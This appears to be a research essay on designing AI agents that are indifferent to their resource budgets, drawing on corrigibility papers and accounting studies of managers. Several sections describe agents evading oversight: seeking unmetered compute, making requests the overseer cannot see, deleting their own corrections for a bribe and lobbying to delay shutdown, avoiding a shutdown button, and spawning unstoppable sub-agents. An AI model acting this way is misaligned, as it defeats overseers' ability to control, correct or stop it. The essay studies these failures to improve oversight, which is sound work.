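The other result concerns people interrupting an agent while it is learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it back in. These interruptions make going outside less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay inside, even though nobody intended this.

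Whether interruptions affect what an agent learns depends on the algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action using the best action available next, even if something else then happens, so a person forcing a robot to stop doesn't lower the estimate for the action before the stop. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action actually taken next, including a forced one, so interruptions do lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, meaning that in the long run it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it. They also prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

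The result covers interruptions that temporarily take over the agent's choice of action. A budget cut does more, because it leaves the agent with fewer units. A Q-learning agent that can see its balance will correctly learn that having 5 units is worse than having 10, so it will avoid actions that tend to lead to cuts and, if it can, act to make cuts less likely. Dr. GRPO offers no protection even against simple interruptions, because it learns from the total reward each attempt actually received.

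### Measuring what an agent would pay

The direct way to test for indifference is to offer an agent more budget in exchange for something of known value and measure how much it gives up. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Ramp's request tool comes close. So do the prompts in which Cullen and colleagues let a model trade some of its score for better odds of a longer run, though that trade is for run length rather than budget size.

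Much of the equipment already exists. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that do AI research, charges each use of its services to the agent's budget, blocks paid operations once the budget runs out, and lets the experimenter set how much budget the agent is given. The experimenter would only need to add an offer of more budget at a stated price.

The experimenter would first run the agent many times with each of two grants, without any offers, to see how much the extra budget helps. Then the agent would receive offers at different prices. The price has to be something the agent has learned to care about. Taking points off its score may mean nothing to a policy whose training never mentioned points, but every policy trained by Lamb and colleagues has learned to spend its steps carefully. An offer could therefore use up between 1 and 6 units of the balance and bring 10 more with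 probability 1/2. In the search task with a grant of 10, the results should look like this:

| Agent | Most units it pays for the offer | Chance of success with 10 units | Chance of success with 20 units, given freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Insensitive, always stops after 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, but sure that 10 units are enough | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

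The last row is a real danger because an agent that wants more budget whenever it needs it, but wrongly thinks it has enough, gives the same results as an indifferent one. Lin and colleagues asked five leading models, at every turn of a task, how much more budget they would need. In all four environments, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. On tasks that ended in failure, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and warned of failure only in the last fifth. Agents like these may turn down an offer because they misjudge the task, so the experimenter should tell the agent its measured success rate at each grant before making the offer. An ordinary agent that believes the figures will then accept, while an indifferent one still won't.

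The test also needs a placebo, because an unrelated sentence shifted success by 7.2 points in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues. Some offers could have the same wording, price and odds but provide 10 units of a resource that is useless for the task. If the agent accepts these just as often, it is agreeing to offers in general, and its answers are not evidence about budgets.

Offers should also come at different times. An offer made before work begins tests whether the agent cares about the size of its grant, while an offer made after an unlucky start tests whether it cares about changes to the grant. An agent scored against a benchmark for its final grant might refuse the first and accept the second. Some offers should be for a smaller grant, to detect an agent that would give something up to have less. The experimenter should also make clear that accepting is allowed, because an agent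 that refuses an unauthorized increase may only be obeying the rules.

It takes many refusals to show that an agent won't give anything up. If it refuses every one of 16 independent offers, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. If it refuses all of 500 offers, the upper limit falls to 0.6%.

The agent might also refuse only because it has never had the chance to learn that accepting works. The experimenter could check this by continuing to train it with the offers in place and counting the rounds before it starts to accept. A budget-conditioned policy trained with Gate would probably learn to accept, since it is rewarded for success within the grant and a larger grant makes success more likely. If the experimenter subtracted an accurate compensatory reward after each top-up, accepting would lower the agent's total reward, and it should learn to refuse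 even offers that use up a single unit.

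## What happens when managers are judged relative to their budgets?

Companies and governments were judging managers by ratios, targets and budgets long before anyone trained AI agents, and researchers have measured how the managers responded. Several of these rules have the same form as a ratio mark, a difference mark or a charge per unit, so their history is evidence about how such rules work in practice.

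Evidence from managers applies only partly to designed agents. A designed agent has whatever objective its designers managed to give it, but managers also want free time, a promotion and perhaps a clear conscience, and no scoring rule determines how much these matter to them. They may therefore exploit a rule for reasons unrelated to their score, or leave it unexploited out of honesty or embarrassment.

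### Return on investment and residual income

A large company gives each of its divisions some capital and needs a way to compare their performance. It can use return on investment, which is a division's profit divided by its capital, or residual income, which is the division's profit minus a charge for that capital. The accounting scholar David Solomons argued for residual income in a 1965 book on measuring the performance of divisions.

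In this invented example, capital costs a company 10% a year, and a successful manager and a struggling one can each invest another 50 in a project. The company should want the successful manager's project, which returns 15%, but not the struggling manager's, which returns 8%.

| Division | Capital | Profit | Return on investment | Residual income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 |
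| Successful, with the 15% project | 150 | 27.5 | 18.3% | 12.5 |
| Struggling | 100 | 6 | 6% | −4 |
| Struggling, with the 8% project | 150 | 10 | 6.7% | −5 |

If the company judges managers by return on investment, both choose wrongly. A project raises a division's return only if it earns a higher rate than the division already does, so the successful manager rejects anything below 20% and the struggling one accepts anything above 6%. Dividing an agent's score by its grant has the same effect. With several agents, units would tend to go to the wrong ones, because the most productive would turn down extra units that the least productive would accept.

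Residual income leads both managers to the right choice if the company charges the true cost of capital, but it does not make them indifferent to the size of their budgets. The successful manager gains 2.5 from the project and would give up any smaller amount to get the capital. In the search task, a charge of 0.02 for each unit granted gives the agent a mark of 0.30 with 10 units, 0.35 with 20 and 0.275 with 30, and the mark is highest at about 18. The overseer should also choose about 18 if a unit is worth 0.02 elsewhere, but an agent with 10 units still wants more.

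Managers seem to respond to such a charge. In 1997 James Wallace compared companies that had begun to base bonuses on residual income with similar companies that based them on ordinary earnings, which carry no charge for shareholders' capital. The companies that adopted residual income sold more assets, invested less in new ones and used their remaining assets more intensively, as one would expect when capital stops being free. However, the companies chose the new measure themselves, and some may have been planning to shrink anyway. Because the other companies used ordinary earnings, the comparison also doesn't test whether residual income works better than return on investment.

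### When people propose their own targets

An overseer who doesn't know what an agent can achieve could ask it. Companies do this when they let managers propose the targets that will determine their pay. In research on this practice, a "budget" is usually a target for output, and "budgetary slack" is the amount by which people understate what they can produce.

In *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002), 52 accounting students translated two-digit numbers into letters on a computer. Six correct translations made one unit of output. Over five rounds, each student proposed a target, and an experimenter playing the manager had to accept it. A round paid $1.35 plus 5 cents for every unit above the target, with no deduction for falling short. A student who could make 20 units would therefore earn $1.35 with an honest target and $2.35 with a target of zero.

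This is a difference mark that can't fall below zero, and the students choose their own benchmark. Anyone who cared only about money would choose zero. The students understated their ability more than people had in earlier experiments, but even after five rounds they understated it by much less than would have paid best. Stevens reports that in a 1988 experiment by Waller, people set their targets at 80% of their estimated output on average, although zero would again have paid best.

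Students with stronger concerns about ethics or their reputation understated less. Stevens also varied how much the manager knew about a student's ability. When the manager knew less, students worried less about their reputation, but their ethical concerns stayed about the same. In a 1985 experiment by Young, people felt more pressure to be truthful when their superior knew what they could produce, and those who reported more pressure understated less. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) found that participants whose pay rewarded understatement still judged large amounts of it unethical.

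An agent that cared only about its score would therefore probably exploit the same rule more than the participants in these experiments did. It would choose zero as soon as it understood the formula.

The effect of the pay rule also depends on what the superior knows. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) compared a rule that rewards understatement with one that rewards honest targets. The honest rule reduced understatement when the superior lacked information about people's ability, but the two rules gave similar results when the superior had that information. The choice of rule may still matter for an overseer who knows an agent's ability. People may behave well because somebody would notice if they didn't, but an agent that only maximizes its score will ignore what the overseer knows unless the overseer acts on it.

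Stevens describes a 1991 experiment in which setting a minimum target based on past performance reduced understatement as much as a pay rule designed to encourage honesty. A minimum target should restrain an agent too, because it changes the pay-offs directly. But it also gives the agent a reason to keep its performance low so that later minimums are low too.

Another approach is to make resources depend on the target. In *Using budgets for performance evaluation*, understatement disappeared when superiors used people's proposals both to allocate resources and to judge performance, and people also worked harder and did better. Presumably those who promised little received little to work with. An overseer could likewise use an agent's own forecast to set both its benchmark and its resource budget. But if an extra unit of resources raises the agent's score by more than it raises the benchmark,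 the agent will overstate what it can do to get more.

Targets also tempt people to lie about their results. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* describes a game in which people made words from anagrams over seven rounds. People who had to reach a target created about as many correct words as those who earned a fixed amount per word or competed for a bonus, but they claimed more words that they had not made. When pay jumps at a target, one false word can be worth a lot. An overseer who turns a benchmark into a pass mark creates the same temptation, and should therefore check the finished work instead of relying on the agent's report.

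### A bonus for honest targets

A Soviet reform that began in 1971 tried to make honesty pay. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), explains how it worked. Planners first gave an enterprise a tentative target, T₀, and a tentative bonus. The enterprise then chose its own target, T, which changed the bonus to

planned bonus = tentative bonus + β(T − T₀)

At the end of the period, the planners compared its output, y, with its chosen target:

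final bonus = planned bonus + α(y − T), if y is at least T

final bonus = planned bonus − γ(T − y), if y is below T

An enterprise does best to set an honest target if 0 < α < β < γ. If it promises one unit too few, it loses β from its planned bonus and gains only α for the extra unit. If it promises one unit too many, it gains β but loses γ for the shortfall.

Suppose a factory's manager knows it can make exactly 120 units. The tentative target and bonus are both 100, and the coefficients are α = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 1.3.

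| Target the factory chooses | Planned bonus | Correction at the end | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | +14 | 114 |
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 140 | 140 | −26 | 114 |

Official Soviet guidance required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it, so these coefficients only just comply.

Real enterprises don't know their output in advance. Weitzman shows that one that maximises its expected bonus will choose the target that it has this chance of reaching:

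(γ − β) / (γ − α)

With the coefficients above, the chance is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so the enterprise promises its median output. Planners who dislike shortfalls can raise γ, and the enterprise will promise less but keep its promise more often. A manager who dislikes risk will also promise less.

The rule would work badly for an agent on a single task that either succeeds or fails. With the same coefficients, an agent with a 55% chance of success does best to forecast certain success, and one with a 45% chance does best to forecast certain failure. An overseer should instead ask for a forecast over a batch of tasks. If an agent expects to succeed in 75 of 100 searches, its best forecast is about 75 successes.

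The rule rewards an enterprise for forecasting honestly what it can do with the resources it has. Weitzman assumes that those resources are fixed, so his analysis doesn't address whether the enterprise would want more. An agent would forecast honestly at either a 10-unit or a 20-unit grant, but it would want the larger one, because doubling the grant raises the expected number of successes in 100 searches from 50 to 75 and increases the bonus by about 25. The overseer could cancel this gain by raising T₀ by 25 while keeping the tentative bonus the same, but T₀ would then be a benchmark, with the usual difficulty of estimating how much the larger grant helps.

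### When good results lead to harder targets

Weitzman's bonus formula reduces the ratchet effect, the temptation to hold back now to get easier targets later, but does not remove it. Soviet planners were supposed to fix the targets and coefficients for all five years of a plan in advance, so good work in the first year would not make the second year harder, though it could still affect the next plan. Weitzman also notes that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses, which would defeat the purpose if they did it systematically.

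In a field experiment with workers on piece rates, Bellemare found that productivity was 20% to 40% lower when the firm did not commit to a rate in advance. Workers held back less when they had less time to benefit from a later increase in the rate, which suggests that they were acting strategically. This is some evidence for fixing an agent's benchmark in advance.

Competition can reduce the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in the laboratory that nearly disappeared when they introduced labour market competition. However, in an experiment with a real-effort task, Depew found that the ratchet effect returned when workers could communicate. An overseer who relied on competition would therefore need to keep agents from coordinating. The agents would also have to care about winning future work, and giving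 that stake to agents that lack it would create the problem that competition is meant to solve.

### Money that expires at the end of the year

Government departments often lose any money they have not spent by the end of the financial year. This gives them a reason to keep some in reserve for emergencies, then spend what is left on almost anything in the last few weeks. Liebman and Mahoney tested this in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), using records of American federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year and made up about 9% of the annual total.

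A late rush isn't necessarily wasteful, since some contracts take most of a year to prepare. But Liebman and Mahoney also found that large information technology projects begun at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings. The ratings cover only one kind of spending. They also can't separate projects that were never worth funding from good ones that officials arranged in a hurry, though either would be a problem for the overseer.

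The Department of Justice had special permission to carry unspent money into later years for information technology. Its information technology spending rose only slightly at the end of the year, and the one large contract it signed in the last week had a rating well above average. This is encouraging, but it comes from one department, and a single contract is almost no evidence about quality.

Expiring grants would give an agent a similar reason to spend. Once it has used the units that help most, it will spend the rest on anything that raises its score even slightly. Dividing the score by the grant would not stop this. If the overseer also bases the next grant on how much the agent spent, an agent that cares about later tasks has a reason to use up units that add nothing to its score.

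Letting the agent keep its unspent units would discourage such waste, but would also make a large grant more attractive. An agent that finds its target after 5 of 20 units has 15 left. These are worth nothing to it if they expire, but if it can add them to a grant of 10 for its next search, they raise that search's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.82. The overseer could remove this advantage by reducing the next grant by 15, but then the agent would again have no reason to save units.

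## Where does the value of slack return, and does the indifference last?

Each design for indifference applies only to the resources its designers named, so anything else that helps with the task keeps its full value to the agent. The agent can use these other resources much as a manager with a fixed budget can borrow staff from another department without recording any extra spending.

In the search task, suppose an agent with a compensatory reward could get 10 units of computing time that the overseer's ledger doesn't record. The ledger would still show a grant of 10, so no correction would apply, and the extra units would be worth V(20) − V(10) = 0.25 to the agent. It would spend up to 4 of its recorded units on an even chance of getting them, as an ordinary agent would for an official top-up. The other designs also give the agent a reason to seek unrecorded time. An agent that plans with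 a frozen grant can still find such time in its planning model. If the overseer uses a benchmark for 10 units, the extra time raises the agent's expected ratio from 1 to 1.5. An agent with a fixed weight on each possible grant does better at every grant if it has the extra time.

Indifference can even push an agent from requests that the overseer can see and refuse towards ones that the overseer can't see. Suppose the agent has time for only one request, which uses 1 unit. The official request brings 10 units with probability 0.5, and an unofficial one brings 10 unrecorded units with probability 0.3. An ordinary agent values the official request at 0.598 and the unofficial one at 0.545, so it makes the official request. A compensated agent values the official request at only 0.464 but still values the unofficial one at 0.545. That is more than the 0.50 it expects from getting on with the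 job, so it makes the unofficial request.

### Resources that nobody counts

A program can find an unmetered resource by accident. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers, which nobody had thought to count as an available resource.

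The main unmetered resources for a software agent can be named, but each is hard to count in full.

| Resource | Example | How the overseer could count it | What that would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside compute | A free trial with another provider | Charge for work on outside machines | A website that does a long calculation in reply to a short query |
| Human help | A colleague who looks something up | Charge for people's time | A ten-second hint that saves hours |
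| Stored results | Notes from an earlier search | Charge for saved files | Results that the agent posted on a public page |
| Work by sub-agents | A second agent with its own grant | Add its grant to the first agent's | Agents that the first one persuades but didn't build |

Designers could try to avoid the list by treating anything that raises the agent's expected score as extra budget, but that would include good work. Suppose the agent can spend 2 of its 10 units reading a manual that doubles the speed of its search. The remaining 8 units are then as useful as 16, and its chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.670. If the correction removed the manual's benefit, the agent's chance would be only 0.426, which is what 8 ordinary units give, so it wouldn't read the manual. Designers have to distinguish getting more resources from using them better, and I doubt that any formula does this for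 them.

Soares and colleagues object to a related remedy, adding a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour. If an agent gains from deception, a penalty for deceiving people gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if its designers expect the search to fail. The objection also applies to a list of forbidden resources, because an agent that values extra resources will look for some that aren't on the list. A list still helps against an agent that isn't very inventive, but designers shouldn't rely on it as agents improve.

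An overseer could instead track the agent's total resources through its expected score, which reflects everything the agent could use, including its sub-agents. Holtman's safety-interlock agent stops after a set number of steps or when its expected score in the planning model rises above a limit. In the search task, an agent with 10 units should expect 0.50, so a forecast of 0.75 would suggest it has found the equivalent of 10 more units. A lucky lead would also make the forecast jump, so the overseer would have to investigate before drawing conclusions. The method also needs an explicit forecast, which most language-model agents don't make.

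### Saving units for later tasks

Slack can also regain its value when an agent can save unspent units for a later task. Suppose an agent has two searches, each with a grant of 10 units, and can carry unspent units from the first to the second. It expects to find 1.08 targets in all. A top-up of 10 units before the first search raises this to 1.45, a gain of 0.375, because the agent often finds the first target early and saves the remaining units. If the overseer calculates the deduction from the first search alone, the deduction is only 0.25, so the top-up is still worth 0.125 to an agent that cares about both searches.

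The overseer can close this gap by calculating the correction over all the tasks the agent cares about, but the later tasks may not exist yet. Cancelling unspent units is simpler, though it brings back the waste that expiring budgets cause. An agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to save units for later.

### When a trivial benefit decides

Even if the overseer counts every resource, exact indifference is easily lost, because when two budgets are worth the same to an agent, any side benefit of one, however small, makes the agent prefer it.

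*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a shutdown button. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns what a person values from the person's behaviour.) There is a 10% chance that the agent's goal contains a programming error, and in half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50 points for the people in charge, who can gain at most 2. They can prevent the loss by ordering a shutdown when the agent reaches a certain point on its route. The agent must obey the order, and it receives a correction equal to what it would otherwise have expected from there on. But it can take a detour that avoids that part of the route.

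If the detour slightly lowers the agent's reward, the agent goes to the point and shuts down when told, but if the detour slightly raises its reward, the agent takes it. No instructions can give the people a positive expected score in that second case. Carey sees no reason to expect that the detour would lower the reward, since the agent might well find another use for the button's parts or computing power.

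An agent that would give up nothing to change its budget can still make a large change in either direction for a trivial benefit. Suppose a compensated agent earns an extra 0.001 for keeping its records short, and can shorten them by closing an account that holds 9 of its 10 units. Closing the account lowers its real chance of success from 0.50 to 0.067, but the correction makes up the whole difference of 0.433, so the agent closes it to earn the 0.001. It would also accept 1,000 units it didn't need if doing so earned it the same 0.001.

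Carey also considers a correction that includes the detour, so that the agent is exactly indifferent between avoiding the button and shutting down. This often leaves its choice undefined. A real program still has to do something, so its choice depends on details such as the order of its commands. In his proof about the car factory, Holtman suggests settling ties by taking the shortest sequence of commands, and then the first in alphabetical order. That makes the behaviour predictable, but an overseer wouldn't want the size of a grant to depend on how the commands are spelled.

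The agent could break ties by letting the human decide. Carey objects that an agent with this kind of indifference is tied between shutting down and its best alternative whenever its actions can change the chance of shutdown. It would therefore hand over nearly every decision, which leaves little point in making it autonomous. A narrower rule seems workable for budgets. Among equally good plans, the agent picks one that leaves the ledger alone. This settles exact ties but doesn't help with the 0.001 for short records, because the two options are no longer tied.

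A small penalty does help. If the agent loses 0.01 whenever it changes its own grant, it leaves the account open. It would still close the account for a benefit of 0.02, so the penalty has to exceed the side benefits that are likely to come up. It must also apply only to changes that the agent causes, since a penalty for every change would give the agent a reason to resist the overseer's decisions. That requires somebody to work out who caused what, and Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties returns. (An agent with a preferential gap between the two grants would not need the penalty, because a small bonus doesn't settle its choice.)

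Designers can also make tampering use more resources than it could gain. Holtman describes a stop button that lets the agent pursue its normal goal only while it receives regular messages signed with a secret key. People stop the agent by no longer sending the messages. To disable the button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. An overseer could release a grant in the same way, a few units at a time, each with a signature. This takes little effort with ordinary security methods, and a trivial benefit is unlikely to justify the resources needed for a forgery, but the scheme protects only the recorded grant.

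### Would the agent keep its correction?

An agent that can edit its own program might remove whatever makes it indifferent. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that their correction is unstable in this respect, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward.

Their formula subtracts what the agent expects under the new reward, given how it will actually behave. Suppose the overseer cuts the grant from 10 units to 5. An agent that uses the 5 units well scores 0.293 and receives a correction of 0.207, for a total of 0.50. If it had earlier damaged its program so that it would waste all 5, it would score 0 and receive a correction of 0.50, for the same total. Before the cut, the agent therefore has no reason to look after any part of its program that matters only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found a similar flaw in Armstrong's original approach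 to the shutdown button. An agent that removed its own shutdown function would score very badly once people pressed the button, but the correction would grow to make up the difference.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less, by multiplying the agent's expected value under the new reward by 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. The agent then keeps a small stake in how well it does after the change. They expect that this will make the correction more stable and that the agent will probably still behave as their theorem describes, but they don't prove it.

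The adjustment brings back a little of the value of slack. With ε = 0.01 and a payment made at a set time whether or not the budget has changed, the agent's total is 0.5050 if it keeps 10 units and 0.5075 if it gets 20. The extra ten units are worth 0.0025 to it, a hundredth of what they are worth to an ordinary agent. The adjustment is still worth making, since asking uses up a unit in the search task and the agent wouldn't ask unless ε were above about 0.37. But the overseer must make the payment even when nothing changes. If the payment came only after a change, a cut to 5 units would raise the agent's total from 0.500 to 0.503, so the agent would prefer the cut.

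Holtman's correction for the factory agent instead subtracts what an agent with the original after-press reward function would achieve, even if the real agent has since changed its own. Applying this correction to the budget cut makes self-damage reduce the agent's reward.

| Correction after a cut from 10 units to 5 | Total if the agent uses the 5 units well | Total if it has altered itself to waste them |
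|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and O'Rourke, in full | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke, with ε = 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
| Holtman | 0.500 | 0.207 |

Holtman's agent has a large stake in keeping its after-cut goal but is indifferent to whether the cut happens. He proves that the factory agent has this stake in its after-press goal, provided that people might press the button and that the agent has an otherwise equivalent action that leaves its program alone. In simulation, the agent sometimes accepted a change to its reward function that would never affect its choices, but refused any that would. The protection covers the agent's goal but not its tools. The factory agent let its electric production line go to ruin because an agent with the original goal would also do badly with a broken line, so the subtraction shrinks along with the score.

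A sufficiently large bribe overcomes this protection. Holtman invents a "Bribal Cat" that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, then lobbied to delay the button press. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent held out until the Cat offered 5,006 cars. He warns against raising the penalty much further, because the agent might divert its resources into defences against giant meteorites, and anyone who threatened to alter its program could extort cars from it. For an agent on a budget, the natural bribe is free computing time from someone who wants the correction removed.

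### Sub-agents

An agent can keep its own correction and still delegate the work to another agent that has none. Soares and colleagues therefore list five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when people press the button, not prevent them from pressing it, not cause them to press it, build sub-agents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They report that no proposal they examined satisfies all five. Carey, who treats delegation as self-modification, also finds that the fourth condition is not met, because an agent that could gain slightly by removing the parts that carry out a shutdown would do so.

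Holtman replies that part of their negative result comes from the model they used. In that model, the agent's reward function is outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. He puts the function inside the world, where the agent can lose it, and claims that his design meets all five conditions.

The claim rests on a proof about successors, meaning later versions of the agent that carry on with its main goal. The claim also assumes that at least one of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function intact, and that the agent chooses such an action when there is a tie. Holtman concedes that this assumption fails in some worlds, and gives the example of a weasel that chews through the agent's wiring no matter what anyone does.

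The evidence is weaker for sub-agents. In one simulation, the factory agent could build a second petrol line under a sub-agent that would stop on a signal or under an equally expensive one that would never stop. The agent was indifferent between them with the basic correction. When a penalty was added for letting its prospects after the press fall too low, it chose the one that would stop, because unwanted petrol cars would count against it after the press. But if the new line made only petrol engines, none of Holtman's agents would have a reason to make it stoppable, because the reward function counts finished cars, not engines.

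Holtman fills the gap by assuming that capable agents will usually want sub-agents they can stop, in case their plans change. He also suggests that society could make stoppable components cheaper than unstoppable ones. In his 2021 work on planning models, he wrote that the general problem of stopping every sub-agent in an emergency was still unsolved. He thought an agent was unlikely to copy its safety interlocks into a sub-agent, because they wouldn't help the agent score. If the main agent's forecast score rose too high, its interlock would stop it, but a sub-agent already at work would carry on.

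These results are compatible. Soares and colleagues rejected earlier designs, Holtman proved that a later design preserves its goal in successors, and nobody has proved that an agent with that design builds only safe sub-agents. Holtman's two statements about sub-agents do suggest different conclusions, though. An agent may well want the power to stop its sub-agents without giving people the same power.

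The problem is worse for budgets, because a sub-agent's grant can be an unmetered resource. Suppose a compensated agent in the search task builds an ordinary sub-agent and passes it all 10 units. The sub-agent has no correction, so it asks for more, and its chance of success is 0.598. If the first agent gets credit for the find and its own ledger shows no top-up, building the sub-agent raises its expected score from 0.50 to 0.598, so it has a reason to build a sub-agent that asks for more. Adding every sub-agent's grant to the first agent's ledger removes this reason, if the overseer can find all the sub-agents.

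### Agents that care about each other's budgets

The same problem can arise between agents that nobody built as sub-agents. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) describes two self-driving cars that practise for a race on an icy track. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and correct its reward so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice, a habit that would slow it down in the real race, which is in the tropics. Each car is indifferent to its own braking. But the second car, which otherwise has a 40% chance of winning, can force the first onto the ice and then win for certain, so each car learns to force the other into an interruption.

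Two search agents could do something similar by requesting larger budgets for each other. Suppose each starts with 10 units, both score 1 if either finds the target, and their combined chance of finding it is 75%. Giving one agent 10 more units raises this chance to 87.5%. That agent has 0.125 deducted from its score, but the other keeps the full gain. Each agent therefore benefits from requesting a top-up for the other but not for itself.

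Armstrong's solution corrects every agent's reward after a change to any one agent. When controllers brake the first car, its chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0, so it receives 0.6. The second car's chance rises from 0.4 to 1, so it loses 0.6. Neither car gains from forcing the other onto the ice. In the search example, both agents would lose 0.125 after either received a top-up.

To calculate these corrections, the designers need to know how each agent would behave under each combination of rewards. They also need an agreed definition of the best policy for agents that respond to one another. In a comment on the proposal, David Manheim points out that an agent that joins later could upset the balance, because the existing corrections don't account for it. New agents would join often in a company that starts and stops agents all day.

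### What a trained model learns

The proofs so far concern agents that maximise the reward their designers wrote down. Holtman extends his to agents that learn how the world works as they go, but their designers still write the goal. A language model gets its goals, so far as it has any, from training, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.

Suppose designers give a model a tool for requesting more budget and subtract an accurate compensatory reward after every top-up, and the model stops using the tool. It may have become indifferent to its budget, it may have acquired a habit of avoiding that tool, or it may still want to finish its tasks but have learned that top-ups don't raise its reward in this setting. Training can't distinguish these possibilities because they all earn the same reward. They can lead to different behavior once training is over and the model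 is in use without corrections. A model that wants to finish its tasks has a reason to request more budget as soon as it sees that 10 more units would raise its chance of success from 0.50 to 0.75. A model with only the habit may ignore the old tool but use a new one.

A neutral reward doesn't guarantee neutral behaviour. In the GRPO training that Liu, Chen and colleagues examined in 2025, the reward ignored length, but the update rule still favoured long wrong answers over short wrong ones.

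The 2026 experiments by Cullen and colleagues bear more directly on this question. Their training roughly halved the models' average probability of giving up score to change the odds of a long run, although the training never included that choice. It is encouraging that some of the intended indifference carried over to a new situation, but not all of it did. The tests recorded only choices, so they can't show whether the models' remaining tendency to give up score came from a goal, a habit or confusion. Neither experiment used a compensatory reward for budget changes, and it is unknown how a language model would generalise from one.

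An overseer who can't tell what a model has learned can still enforce the model's spending cap with billing software that the model doesn't control. Carey's game supports this. If left to decide for itself, an agent with the faulty goal ignores an order to shut down, and the people's expected score is negative whatever they do. If the designers hard-code obedience to the order, the people can expect 0.9 points despite the faulty goal. This protection fails once the agent finds a way to bypass the shutdown button, and an agent with a hard spending cap can bypass the cap by using any unmetered resource.
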